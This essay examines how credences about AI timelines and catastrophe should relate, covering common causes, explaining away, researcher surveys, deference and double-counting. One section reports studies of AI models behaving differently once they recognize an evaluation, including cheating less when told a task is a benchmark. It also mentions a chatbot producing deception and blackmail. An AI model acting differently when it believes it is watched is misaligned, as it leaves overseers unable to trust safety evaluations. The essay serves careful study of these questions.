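These cases have little bearing on AI forecasts, but some of the other objections do. One is that the common cause principle applies only to distinct events. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, hitting the inner region is correlated with hitting the outer one because every hit on the inner region is also a hit on the outer one. Similarly, "takeover by 2035" and "powerful AI by 2035" are correlated because the first entails the second, so the correlation doesn't need a common cause to explain it.

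T and R may also have more than one common cause, in which case knowing about one leaves some of the correlation in place. The fork above assumed that T and R are independent given H. That assumption fails if competition between companies both speeds up AI and makes developers careless, because early arrival would then be a warning sign even to someone who knew whether scaling suffices. It also fails if early arrival is itself dangerous because it leaves less time for safety work. Most people who worry about AI probably believe some mixture of a chain and a fork.

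The most important objection for AI may be that common causes are too easy to find. Mathematicians have proved that any correlation in an ordinary probability model has a common cause in some larger model, so the principle can't be refuted unless one says more about what counts as a cause. A person who wants their timelines and their catastrophe estimate to rise together can always think of an H that would link them. Such an H should move their credences only as far as they have reason to believe it and to think it makes catastrophe more likely.

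### Moving together without depending on each other

Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. The philosopher Elliott Sober used them as a counterexample to Reichenbach's common cause principle, since bread tends to be more expensive in years when the sea is higher, yet the two have no common cause. The usual answer is that successive years aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, so two rising trends don't show the kind of correlation the principle covers.

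Suppose someone kept a diary from 2022 to 2026 in which their credence in short timelines and their credence in catastrophe both rose almost every month. The diary shows that the two credences moved together over time, but not that they depend on each other, meaning that the person would change one credence on learning that the other claim was true.

The probability of a single observation can be a product of two factors, one for T and one for R. In that case beliefs that were independent beforehand stay independent after both have moved. Suppose T starts at 20%, R starts at 10%, and the two are independent. A new system appears whose release has one feature that is four times as probable if T is true and another, unrelated feature that is twice as probable if R is true:

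| | Chance of E if R is true | Chance of E if R is false |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 48% | 24% |
| T is false | 12% | 6% |

T rises to 50% and R to 18.2%. The credence in both together is 9.1%, which is 50% × 18.2%, so T and R are still independent, and learning that T is true would leave R at 18.2%. A hundred such observations in a row would raise both credences each time and still leave T and R independent.

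Evidence can change two beliefs and also make them independent. In the fork, T and R are dependent at first because learning that powerful AI was coming soon would make H, and therefore R, more likely. Evidence strong enough to make H certain would raise T from 30% to 60% and R from 15% to 30%, and T and R would then be independent.

Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, distinguish static constraint, which is how far people's political opinions go together at one time, from dynamic constraint, where a change in one opinion changes another. In survey experiments on the general public and political elites, they found that persuading people on one issue need not move their views on related issues, even among people whose opinions fit together neatly. A later note, *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)*, corrects nine misstatements and leaves the finding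 intact, with an average effect on the related opinions that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same could be true of beliefs about AI. If a survey found that people with short timelines also have high catastrophe estimates, we couldn't infer from it whether those people would revise one after changing the other, or whether they should.

### Explaining away

An observation can also make independent beliefs dependent. If two unrelated things could each have produced what we saw, evidence for one makes the other less probable, an effect called explaining away. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel, 2013) gives the example of a good harvest, which makes it more likely that the farmer used an efficient fertilizer. Learning that the weather was extraordinarily good makes the fertilizer less likely again, even though farmers don't choose fertilizer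 according to weather they can't foresee.

Safety tests have the same structure. A model may behave well in a test because it is aligned or because it recognizes the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being aligned and, independently, a 40% chance of recognizing the test. An aligned model has a 95% chance of passing either way. A misaligned model has a 90% chance of passing if it recognizes the test and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

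| Case | Credence before | Chance of passing | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, recognized the test | 20% | 0.95 | 19% | 25.5% |
| Aligned, did not recognize it | 30% | 0.95 | 28.5% | 38.3% |
| Misaligned, recognized the test | 20% | 0.90 | 18% | 24.2% |
| Misaligned, did not recognize it | 30% | 0.30 | 9% | 12.1% |

A pass raises the credence that the model is aligned from 50% to 64%. If researchers then find that the model recognized the test, that credence falls to 51%, so the pass is almost no evidence of alignment. If they find that the model didn't recognize the test, the credence rises to 76%. A pass also raises the credence that the model recognized the test to 50%, and independent proof that the model is aligned would bring that credence back down to 40%.

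Two possible causes of an observation don't always compete like this. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the exact condition, which compares two products. The first is the chance of the observation when both causes are present times its chance when neither is. The second is its chance when only one cause is present times its chance when only the other is. If the first product is smaller, each cause explains away the other. In the test, the first is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, and the second is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. If the products are equal, the causes stay independent, as in the previous example, where the chances were 48%, 24%, 12% and 6%.

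If the "both and neither" product is larger, evidence for one cause raises the probability of the other. The same paper gives the example of smoke from a fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Serious damage by an AI system may be similar, since it probably takes a system that is both capable and misaligned. After such damage, learning that the system was highly capable should make someone more confident that it was misaligned, because damage by an incapable system would have some other explanation.

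So whether recognizing a test explains away a pass depends on how recognition affects a misaligned model's behaviour. If it has no effect, the 90% in the table becomes 30%, and a pass raises the probability of alignment to 76% whether or not the model recognized the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models detect tests, raises the possibility that a model behaves worse when it knows its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A pass would then be stronger evidence of alignment if the model recognized the test.

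The 2026 measurements differ between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. Taken at face value, it means that a run without cheating favours "this model never cheats" over "this model is like Fable 5.2" by a ratio of about 1.5 without the line and less than 1.1 with it. For Fable 5.1 the ratios are 2.3 and 2.1, so telling the model about the test hardly changes the strength of the evidence.

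Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured made its behavior much better when the description was right and much worse when it was wrong. So when one of these models passes, the rival explanation to its being safe is that it guessed what the test measured. Merely noticing the test doesn't explain much.

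Without such measurements, evaluators may be able to conclude little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. Without that estimate, nobody can fill in the third row of the table.

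## What GPT-3 and ChatGPT were evidence for

In mid-2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model (a system trained to predict the next word of a text). It had 175 billion adjustable parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and could often pick up a new task from a few examples. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 trained to hold a conversation, and let anyone use it for free. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

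Some people who followed the field closely had changed their minds before the public saw any of this. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did most of the work on a long forecast of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) just before and after GPT-3 came out. By August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT, her median estimate had moved ten years earlier over two years, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her probability of arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she calculated that this implied a likelihood ratio of about 3.

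Much of that 3 came from thinking rather than from watching new models. Cotra's first reason was that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is a lower bar than automating science in general. She gave less weight to the continued success of larger models, because her forecast had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work.

Bengio and Hinton revised their views on both AI capabilities and danger in early 2023, after ChatGPT's release. By contrast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* that he had already expected language models to improve quickly, so the new ones should not have surprised him much. When he used one, he still had a gut reaction, as if to a "fire alarm," and became more worried. He suspects that this was a mistake, and that he should have been as worried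 beforehand.

### Four features of one event

"ChatGPT came out" is several observations, and they bear on different beliefs.

One claim that GPT-3 and ChatGPT supported is that known methods kept working as developers made models larger. This is direct evidence about timelines. For many people, it affects the probability of catastrophe only through timelines. For someone who thinks that scaling produces systems nobody understands, it is an example of the fork from the previous section, because the same fact directly raises the probability of both short timelines and catastrophe.

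The models also learned by imitating human text, which bears on alignment and misuse. Carlsmith admits that he had once failed to imagine that people could just talk to a capable AI, and had pictured something closer to very precise programming. An optimist can argue that a system that understands ordinary requests is easier to instruct, though it may not care about them. A pessimist can point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 produced deception, manipulation and blackmail. Neither argument depends on a view about when human-level AI will arrive.

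After ChatGPT came out, companies also hurried to release AI products. Google declared a "Code Red", and Microsoft's chief executive announced that "the race starts today". Companies in a race probably take less care, which makes AI more dangerous whatever year it arrives. A race also attracts investment, so ChatGPT's release helped shorten timelines as well as being evidence that they were short. Someone can therefore raise their estimate of catastrophe because of both the reduced care and the shorter timelines without double-counting.

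Public alarm is evidence in the other direction. In 2023 researchers signed two widely publicized letters, and governments in the US, the UK and the EU began to discuss regulation. For anyone who thinks precautions work, this response directly lowers the risk of catastrophe, and regulation might also lengthen timelines. Carlsmith grants that the world was more sympathetic than some pessimists had expected, which gave them reason for hope.

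Some invented likelihood ratios show how these features can combine. Suppose someone with a 10% catastrophe estimate assigns 1.15 to the gains from scale, 0.8 to the imitation of human text, 1.3 to the race and 0.85 to the alarm, and treats the four as independent given either catastrophe or no catastrophe. The product is 1.02, so the estimate stays at about 10%. Someone who starts at the same estimate but reads the imitation of human text as a warning, and assigns it 1.2, ends up at 14.5%, though both may have shortened their timelines by the same amount.

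### Evidence that people already expected

The first section introduced the rule that a person's possible future credences must average out to their present one. Yudkowsky named this rule conservation of expected evidence. It allows large changes of mind, but it limits how far an event can move someone who already expected it.

If someone gave an observation E probability q beforehand, seeing E can raise their credence in a hypothesis H from p to at most p/q. This is because P(H given E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and P(H and E) can't be larger than P(H). Someone who was 80% sure in 2021 that a system like ChatGPT would exist by 2023, and who put catastrophe at 10%, could consistently raise that 10% to at most 12.5% when it appeared. The same limit explains Cotra's small update on scaling. If she was 95% sure that deep learning would go two more years without hitting a wall, seeing that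 happen could raise her 80% to at most 84%.

Carlsmith gives a related limit. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will later be x times as high, so nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double. Suppose someone at 5% thinks there is a 60% chance of ending up at 10% or more. Those cases alone bring their expected future credence to at least 6%, so their current credence should already be at least that high. The limit is severe for very confident people. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, which leaves at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

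In his main example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42%. But before GPT-6 arrives, the person may guess that a scary GPT-6 would put them at only 20%, which makes today's estimate 18%. Then a scary GPT-6 arrives, and they jump to 50%. An event with probability 80% can raise an 18% credence to at most 22.5%, so either the old number or the new one is wrong. Such a person would also lose money in principle. They would agree in advance that, if GPT-6 is scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. Once a scary GPT-6 arrived, they would value that ticket at $50.

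Carlsmith found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he published a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. These implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. He realized that he expected to be much more frightened when he faced such a system than an 8% chance would justify, and he soon raised the 5% to more than 10%.

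A person can still correctly expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who leads the researcher surveys discussed below. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would raise your chance of dying to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position, so some of the increase in worry in 2023 may have been both predictable and reasonable. A jump from 8% to 50% would need evidence about the size of the waterfall.

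One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the essay on the grounds that a future self passes nothing back to the present one, so only present reasons can matter. That is true, but the argument still holds, because imagining GPT-6 helps people find out which conditional credences they already hold. The same reader doubted that anyone has well-defined probabilities over all their future beliefs. Carlsmith largely concedes this. He says that a person whose old number was wrong should say "oops" and change it, and he allows that a frightened future self can be the mistaken one, as when someone with a flying phobia boards a plane.

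Another reply challenged the idea that the progress was foreseeable. Around 2018 to 2021, some people relied on OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so they expected progress to stall unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like 6 to 10 months, which left much more room for growth. The models of 2022 and 2023 were therefore new evidence for anyone who had believed that argument.

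### What the researcher surveys found

The best evidence on how AI researchers as a group responded comes from two surveys by AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, and 738 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences answered it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. The next survey, in October 2023, repeated most of the questions, and 2,778 researchers from six publication venues answered, 15% of those contacted.

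For human-level AI, the survey asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. Another version asked about the automation of all occupations. On risk, some respondents gave a probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Others gave the probability of the same outcome from people's inability to control AI. Nearly everyone also estimated the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, with human extinction as the example. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the two years:

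| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that AI can do all tasks | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that AI can do all occupations | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extinction or disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI: median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, from inability to control AI: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome: median | 5% | 5% |
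| Extremely bad long-run outcome: mean | 14% | 9% |

The 13-year shift and the unchanged medians are both real, but 2047 is the year in which the average of all the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the date the median researcher gave. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) took the median of the curves instead, combined the questions on tasks and occupations, and got 2073 from the same data. The wording of the questions also mattered. Researchers who named a year for each probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years forecast in 2022, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

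The risk estimates may have stayed the same because respondents saw no link between the two questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Seeing no link can also be a considered view, because the extinction question has no date. Someone who thinks AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives should not change their answer.

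Even a strong link between AI timelines and extinction risk would hardly show in people's stated estimates. Suppose a researcher's probability of human-level AI by 2050 rose from 35% to 50%, and they put the chance of extinction at 8% if it arrived by then and 4% if it didn't. Their overall estimate of extinction risk should rise from 5.4% to 6%. If they rounded to the nearest 5%, they would answer 5% both times.

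Coarse answers could also hide larger changes. Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied so much that the true mean could have risen by about 4 points without the survey detecting it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* rejects the more radical worry that people write 5% when they mean something like one in a million, since such people would more naturally write 0% or 1%. But in another study, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events. An effect of that size would make the 5% nearly meaningless, though it would affect the comparison between years less, because AI Impacts used the same wording both times.

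Rounding can't explain the fall from 14% to 9% in the last row, where the samples were larger (559 and 2,704). Reassurance from the event may have outweighed the effect of shorter timelines, as in the invented example above. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell a little, so perhaps using ChatGPT made advanced AI seem more ordinary. Or the 2023 respondents may have been different people, though Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinion from inviting authors from more venues.

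My own weighting of these would put the arithmetic first, since it explains flat medians without assuming anything odd about the respondents.

 

The surveys can't show whether the timing of AI has no link to extinction risk or has effects that offset each other. They compare two groups of people and don't ask anyone how likely extinction is if AI arrives early or if it arrives late. Asking the same researchers both questions, before and after a major release, would distinguish the two possibilities.

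Newer surveys haven't done this. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as still to come. A University College London team surveyed 4,260 researchers that summer, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. The team asked what worried researchers most, but did not ask for dates or probabilities of catastrophe. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that existential risk is not a major concern, but a researcher could worry most about misinformation and still put the probability of extinction at 5%.

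By November 2026, AI researchers seem to have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Even a real shift towards caution could come from shorter timelines, from less confidence in alignment, or from worries about jobs and misuse that are unrelated to either.

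## Correlation without evidence or inference: mood, group and deference

Mood, group loyalty, or borrowing both numbers from someone else can make two credences move together without shared evidence or inference. A questionnaire records only the answers, so in survey data these cases look the same as shared evidence or sound inference.

### A general factor of doom

Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022) starts from a survey of climate negotiators and scientists by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger. The survey asked about geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet, and had 723 respondents from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). Experts who expected severe global damage and had little faith in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering than less pessimistic experts. Heninger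 thought this was backwards, since someone who expects the current plan to fail should be more willing to consider another.

He guessed that each expert has an overall sense of how badly climate change will go and consults that feeling to answer specific questions. He called this a general factor of doom and related it to two known biases. In the halo effect, one good or bad belief about a person or brand spreads to all other beliefs about them. In mood affiliation, someone responds to an argument based on how it affects the mood around an issue, not on its merits. He thought the general factor of doom was less emotional than these biases, since the people who show it have detailed arguments. But he was suspicious because those arguments so often led to futures that were either good or bad in every respect.

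He wondered whether the same thing happens in AI alignment research, and listed nine questions whose answers might reveal it. The table paraphrases the questions, next to the answers that one reader, posting as leogao, gave in the comments on Heninger's post.

| Question | leogao's answer |
|---|---|
| How soon will someone develop AGI? | Probably soon, with a lot of uncertainty |
| How fast will takeoff be? | Mostly assumes fast |
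| How fragile are good values? | Fragile, though a much weaker claim would do |
| How hard is it to teach an AI a value system? | Not hard, and not where the danger lies |
| How hard is it to make AGI corrigible (willing to accept correction)? | Hard |
| Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones? | Yes, but they won't change enough minds |
| How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment? | Over 90% |
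| How hard is it to design good rules for AI development? | Fairly easy, if enforcement is left aside |
| How hard is it to put such rules into force? | Hard |

Heninger expected some of these answers to correlate for good reasons, though people would disagree about which. Someone might sort the questions into "is AGI simple?" and "is aligning things hard?" and expect correlations within each set but not between them. Correlations across all nine questions would surprise him, and he would take them as a sign of a general factor.

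He admitted that he had no good evidence, only a vague impression that many people's answers go together. He spot-checked three pairs of questions in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and none looked correlated. One pair was the probability of extinction through loss of control and the probability of human-level AI within ten years. But the respondents were machine-learning researchers, not safety researchers, and he couldn't tell whether they had detailed models of the future or no model at all. He also mentioned a graph, labelled "wildly out-of-date", in which two doom-related beliefs did seem to correlate, with people bunched at the extremes.

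The climate result is a poor illustration of his idea. In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg explains that she had expected the same pattern as Heninger and was just as surprised by the result. The pattern did appear when she and Zitzelsberger looked at beliefs about each expert's own country, where experts who foresaw heavy damage were more open to geoengineering. General gloom should have affected views on geoengineering in the same way whether experts were pessimistic about the world or about their own country.

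Ape in the coat, a reader of Heninger's post, also suggested that experts committed to cutting emissions may see geoengineering as a rival, because the better it works, the less the cuts matter. Another reader objected that no single policy solves climate change (closing every coal plant would remove at most a fifth of emissions), so the two approaches ought to complement each other. Ape in the coat thought something similar happened in AI safety, where people who hope a small group of researchers will solve alignment are pessimistic about regulating the industry. If so, attachment to one solution would make people's answers correlate even without a general sense of doom.

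### When one background view explains many answers

Several replies defended the correlations. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) should correlate heavily, and that he was surprised they didn't correlate more. Short timelines and a fast takeoff leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. He also thought that short timelines and fast takeoff go together, because both depend on how hard AGI is to build. If it needs enormous computing power, it will arrive late and progress towards it will be gradual.

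There is also a link in the opposite direction, which Heninger attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A slow takeoff means that AI speeds up research earlier, which brings AGI closer. Kokotajlo accepted this but judged the effect too weak to reverse the overall correlation. So even people who agree that the answers should be linked can disagree about whether the correlation is positive or negative.

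Richard Korzekwa identified a background view that would produce much of the pattern, namely that AGI is an "attractor state" that current research will fall into by default and with little warning. This view implies short timelines and fast takeoff. It also implies that alignment is difficult, that a failed first attempt would be disastrous, and that coordination is hard, since people cannot organize around something that happens suddenly and by accident. This is the fork described earlier, with the attractor view as the common cause, and someone with good reason to hold the view is justified in giving all of the correlated answers.

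But Korzekwa listed four other opinions that often accompany these and that the attractor view doesn't explain:

- Early accidents won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody will pour resources into AGI even against serious efforts to stop it.
- Narrow AI has basically no strategic importance.
- Computing will keep getting cheaper at about the current rate.

A broader view, that it is hard to align anything, including institutions and civilizations, would explain some of them. He still found the case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo largely agreed. He said the four should be only mildly related to timelines and takeoff, so they would be a good test of how much a doom factor biases people.

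leogao made the most general defence, which is that many of the nine questions probe the same underlying model from different directions, so a coherent person's answers ought to be related. The answers in the table fit this claim fairly well. They are mostly pessimistic, but they break ranks on teaching values and, leaving enforcement aside, on designing rules. A person answering from mood alone would have had little cause to make those exceptions.

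### What surveys of experts show

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and also rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety.

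The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

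These clusters are weak evidence of a doom factor, because the beliefs in each one support one another. For example, if AI systems will have no goals, they will not resist being turned off, and the risk is smaller. The statement that some AIs may have a welfare people should care about hardly correlated with the rest, which also counts against a doom factor, since a general enthusiasm or distaste for AI might have been expected to affect it. The links are loose, because Field connected two beliefs wherever their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

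The experts' views also varied with their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. But the data fit the reverse explanation, that people's views affect what they read, just as well, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

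The small sample also leaves room for group effects. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship. The safety researchers disagreed strongly with the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about, while academics on average were close to neutral. Combining groups that differ in this way can create a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose a survey reaches equal numbers of people from two communities. In the first, 80% have short timelines and 80% expect a catastrophe. In the second, both figures are 20%. Within each community the two opinions are independent. In the combined results, 68% of those with short timelines expect a catastrophe, compared with 32% of everyone else.

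A survey within one community avoids that problem. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled their attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between AGI date and risk was only −0.25. Timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 respondents the true correlation could plausibly be close to zero.

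The way attendees were selected may have hidden a stronger correlation. If either short timelines or pessimism about alignment is enough to bring someone to such a meeting, attendees with long timelines will mostly have come because they think AI is very dangerous. This is another case of explaining away, and it would weaken the correlation that Kokotajlo expects.

The summit also shows how a group can come to agree. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the risk that people use AI to seize power. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, circulated memos by prominent members arguing for this priority, and then reported the agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The organizers replied that attendees had voted those memos up the list, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

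### Deference

Adopting the opinion of someone better informed is often sensible, and their estimate is evidence. But when many people do this and then learn from one another, they can count the same evidence more than once. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote timelines have worked out their own. People may be treating one another's views as separate pieces of evidence when those views all come from about ten people.

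Treating repeated opinions as independent can cause a large error. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 20% chance and hears from ten friends who all expect AGI soon. Suppose also that each independent opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the friends reached their views independently, the credence should rise to 94%. If all ten are repeating one forecaster, it should rise only to 27%.

Deference also links different beliefs. If half of a community takes both its timelines and its catastrophe estimate from one pessimist, and the other half takes both from one optimist, the two beliefs will correlate perfectly across hundreds of people, even though a survey of them would reflect only two people's opinions. Someone who takes timelines from one forecaster and a catastrophe estimate from another may instead end up with inconsistent numbers, like the 10% and 15% in the example about entailment.

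In October 2022, 91 users of the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum reported whom they deferred to on AI timelines. The most frequent answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The respondents chose to take part, and some may have claimed independence because it sounds better. One reader of the results said that even views that felt like their own were heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, which had reached them through the people around them.

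Some forecasters try to limit the effects of deference. *Broad Timelines* gives probabilities close to the writer's own view before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". The writer adds that this view is hard to separate from deference, because it came out of conversations with many people.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Heninger proposed asking people questions about the same danger that have no obvious connection to each other. His climate examples included how much a degree of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. He also wanted to know whether people who are gloomy about one field are gloomy about others.

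A tournament that ended shortly before he wrote had already collected data on the second question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the risks from AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for the other two. Beliefs about AI timelines can't explain this pattern. Low confidence in governments might, since it makes all three dangers seem worse. Differences in how people turn words into numbers might too, because someone who writes 1% for "very unlikely" will look more pessimistic on every question than someone who writes 0.01%.

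In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The more concerned a group was about AI, the worse it rated local hazards such as speeding and drunk driving, which have less to do with AI than nuclear weapons do. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to a general worldview. No view about AI implies that local drivers speed or drink more, so this is the best evidence of a general factor of worry, though some people may simply tick the stronger option on any questionnaire. The respondents were also members of the public, whose worries may be less considered than a forecaster's credences.

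Another test is to compare people who are equally confident in the attractor view. If that view explains why timelines and catastrophe estimates correlate, the correlation should vanish among them. A correlation that persists would suggest mood, group loyalty or a different background view. But the test can mislead in both directions. If confidence in the attractor view is measured crudely, some correlation would remain even if the view explained all of it. And if gloom led people to adopt the view, the correlation would vanish even though mood had caused it. Korzekwa's four opinions help here because the attractor view gives no reason for them to correlate with timelines.

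Most respondents to a small survey in October 2022 were readers of Astral Codex Ten, and 37 of them let the organizer publish their answers. He expected people who thought aligned AI would at first be much harder to build than misaligned AI to predict a longer wait for alignment. The two answers were almost unrelated, so these people weren't basing every answer on one feeling.

Heninger also suggested randomly assigning "doomy" or "not doomy" to each of his nine questions and trying to write a plausible future that fits. If most of the 512 combinations make sense, something other than logic must explain why real opinions cluster.

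Credences that respond to evidence should move when there is something to learn. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament, with rewards for persuasion, left both sides about where they started. They find this hard to reconcile with careful Bayesian reasoning and easier to explain if people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. Some participants blamed the format, in which comments from teammates could take more than a week to arrive. The institute returned to the disagreement in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Field's experts each read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story, and none of the four had a clear effect.

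*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience's mean estimate of existential risk rose by about 6 points, to 56.9%, after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions with Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard little about the subject beforehand and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The event revealed no new facts about AI, but the arguments were new to some of the audience, and learning an argument can justify a change of mind. Social pressure would probably produce the same pattern, since newcomers have less settled views to defend. Asking the same people again some months later would help to distinguish learning from social pressure. Asking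 for their timelines before and after the event would also help, because an argument about how dangerous superhuman AI would be gives no reason to expect it sooner.

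## Double-counting a single observation

Double-counting means letting the same information raise or lower a credence more than once. It usually happens when people encounter the information through several routes and treat each encounter as new evidence. In November 2026, one report about one AI company reached forecasters directly, through other forecasters, and through models fitted to it.

### Four ways to count the same thing twice

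The simplest mistake is to update twice on one observation. In the earlier chain example, a new system (E) was four times as likely if powerful AI would arrive within ten years (T) as if it would not, so seeing it raised the probability of T from 20% to 50%. Someone might make that update in January, watch a demonstration of the same system in March, and multiply the odds by 4 again. They would end up at 80%, despite learning nothing new in March.

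Another mistake is to update a conclusion through an intermediate belief and then update it again on the same observation. E affected the probability of an AI catastrophe (R) only through T, raising it from 14% to 20%. Someone who then decides that the system is also alarming in its own right, and multiplies the odds on R by 4, moves them from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. Even certainty about T would raise R only to 30%. The 4 was E's likelihood ratio for T, not for R, and the 20% already included E's whole effect on R.

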